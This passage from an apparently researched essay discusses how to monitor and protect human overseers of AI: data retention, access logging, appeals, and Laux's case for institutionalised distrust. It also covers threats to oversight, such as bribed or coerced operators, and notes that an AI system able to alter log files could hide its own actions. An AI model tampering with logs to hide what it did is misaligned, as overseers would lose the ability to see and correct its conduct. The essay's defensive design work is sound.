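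Published data can also reveal more than its publisher intended. The NTSB released a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies, from its investigation of a UPS cargo plane crash in November 2025. NDTV reports that somebody used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from it, and that the agency then temporarily closed public access to its investigation files. Future software could similarly identify people in anonymised gaze data that an employer has published or shared, so deleting data that nobody needs is safer than keeping it.

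*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses human oversight as a possible target for attack and warns that criminals or hostile governments could bribe or threaten operators, or steal their login details. Detailed monitoring records may add to this risk if they reveal an operator's habits or personal problems. The paper recommends training, clear procedures for reporting threats and secure channels for whistleblowers. Operators who expect punishment for every irregularity may hesitate to use those channels.

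Ditz and colleagues also point out that anyone who can alter the log files, including an AI system, can hide what they have done. So neither the operator nor the AI system should be able to change the log. Nor should managers, who may want to remove evidence of their own mistakes. The paper is a theoretical analysis of a generic system, so it identifies possible attacks without estimating how likely they are.

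### Institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), starts from evidence that the people who oversee AI may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues that institutions should build distrust into their rules, without anyone having to suspect a particular overseer, as democracies do when they limit terms of office and let courts review officials' decisions. Under his principles, overseers should justify their decisions, decide collectively, work transparently, serve for limited periods and have limited powers, and people should be able to challenge their decisions.

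Laux's concern that the people who oversee AI can be incompetent or badly motivated also applies to the people who monitor them. An employer could require two people to approve any request to identify an operator, one from management and one chosen by the operators. Both would give written reasons. The gatekeeper could serve for two years, so that neither side has time to gain too much influence over that person.

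Overseeing the monitors need not require an endless chain of further monitors if people check each other. Managers can review operators' decisions while operators' representatives review managers' use of the records, and an outside auditor can sample both. Each check takes time, and too much suspicion may weaken the motivation of people who already take the work seriously. A company should probably reserve the strictest controls for video and other records that identify a person.

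### Purpose, access, retention and appeal

Employers who want cooperation have to decide whether the same data can serve both safety and discipline. Keeping the two apart encourages honesty, but leaves open what to do with an operator who keeps missing planted errors despite coaching. One answer is to treat this as a question of fitness for the task, moving the operator to other work without cutting pay, and to reserve discipline for recklessness. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, since operators may otherwise have to choose between a good safety record and high output.

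Access rules are easier to enforce if the system records who opened which file and why, and notifies the operator afterwards. Limiting access by job title would not have prevented what the truckers complained about, because the employees they accused had been assigned to review the footage. A company could compare how often reviewers open each driver's footage with the number of events it has to investigate. If reviewers open one driver's footage ten times as often per event as other drivers', the company should find out why.

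The right retention period depends on how long problems take to surface. Many cockpit recorders kept only two hours of audio. One Mile at a Time describes how investigators lost the cockpit conversation from an American Airlines jet because it continued its journey after taxiing onto an active runway at New York's JFK airport. The FAA has since adopted a recommendation to extend the recording time to 25 hours, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. For an AI operator, suppose 90% of incidents come to light within 30 days. Keeping records for a year instead of 30 days would preserve evidence on at most another 10% of incidents, but it would let a thief or a curious manager find about twelve times as much about each person.

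The employer could keep appeals possible despite early deletion by letting operators save a clip when they think a warning is wrong, and having someone other than the original reviewer look at it. The results would help find faults in the device, but they couldn't be used to estimate its false alarm rate, since operators will mostly appeal warnings they expect to overturn.

Managers need checking too, and recording their instructions along with other working conditions is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from the approval of an AI system's output oversee that output. A manager with a delivery deadline has the same conflict of interest when investigating a developer who approved output too quickly. Someone with no stake in the deadline should investigate instead, with access to both the manager's instructions and the developer's approvals.
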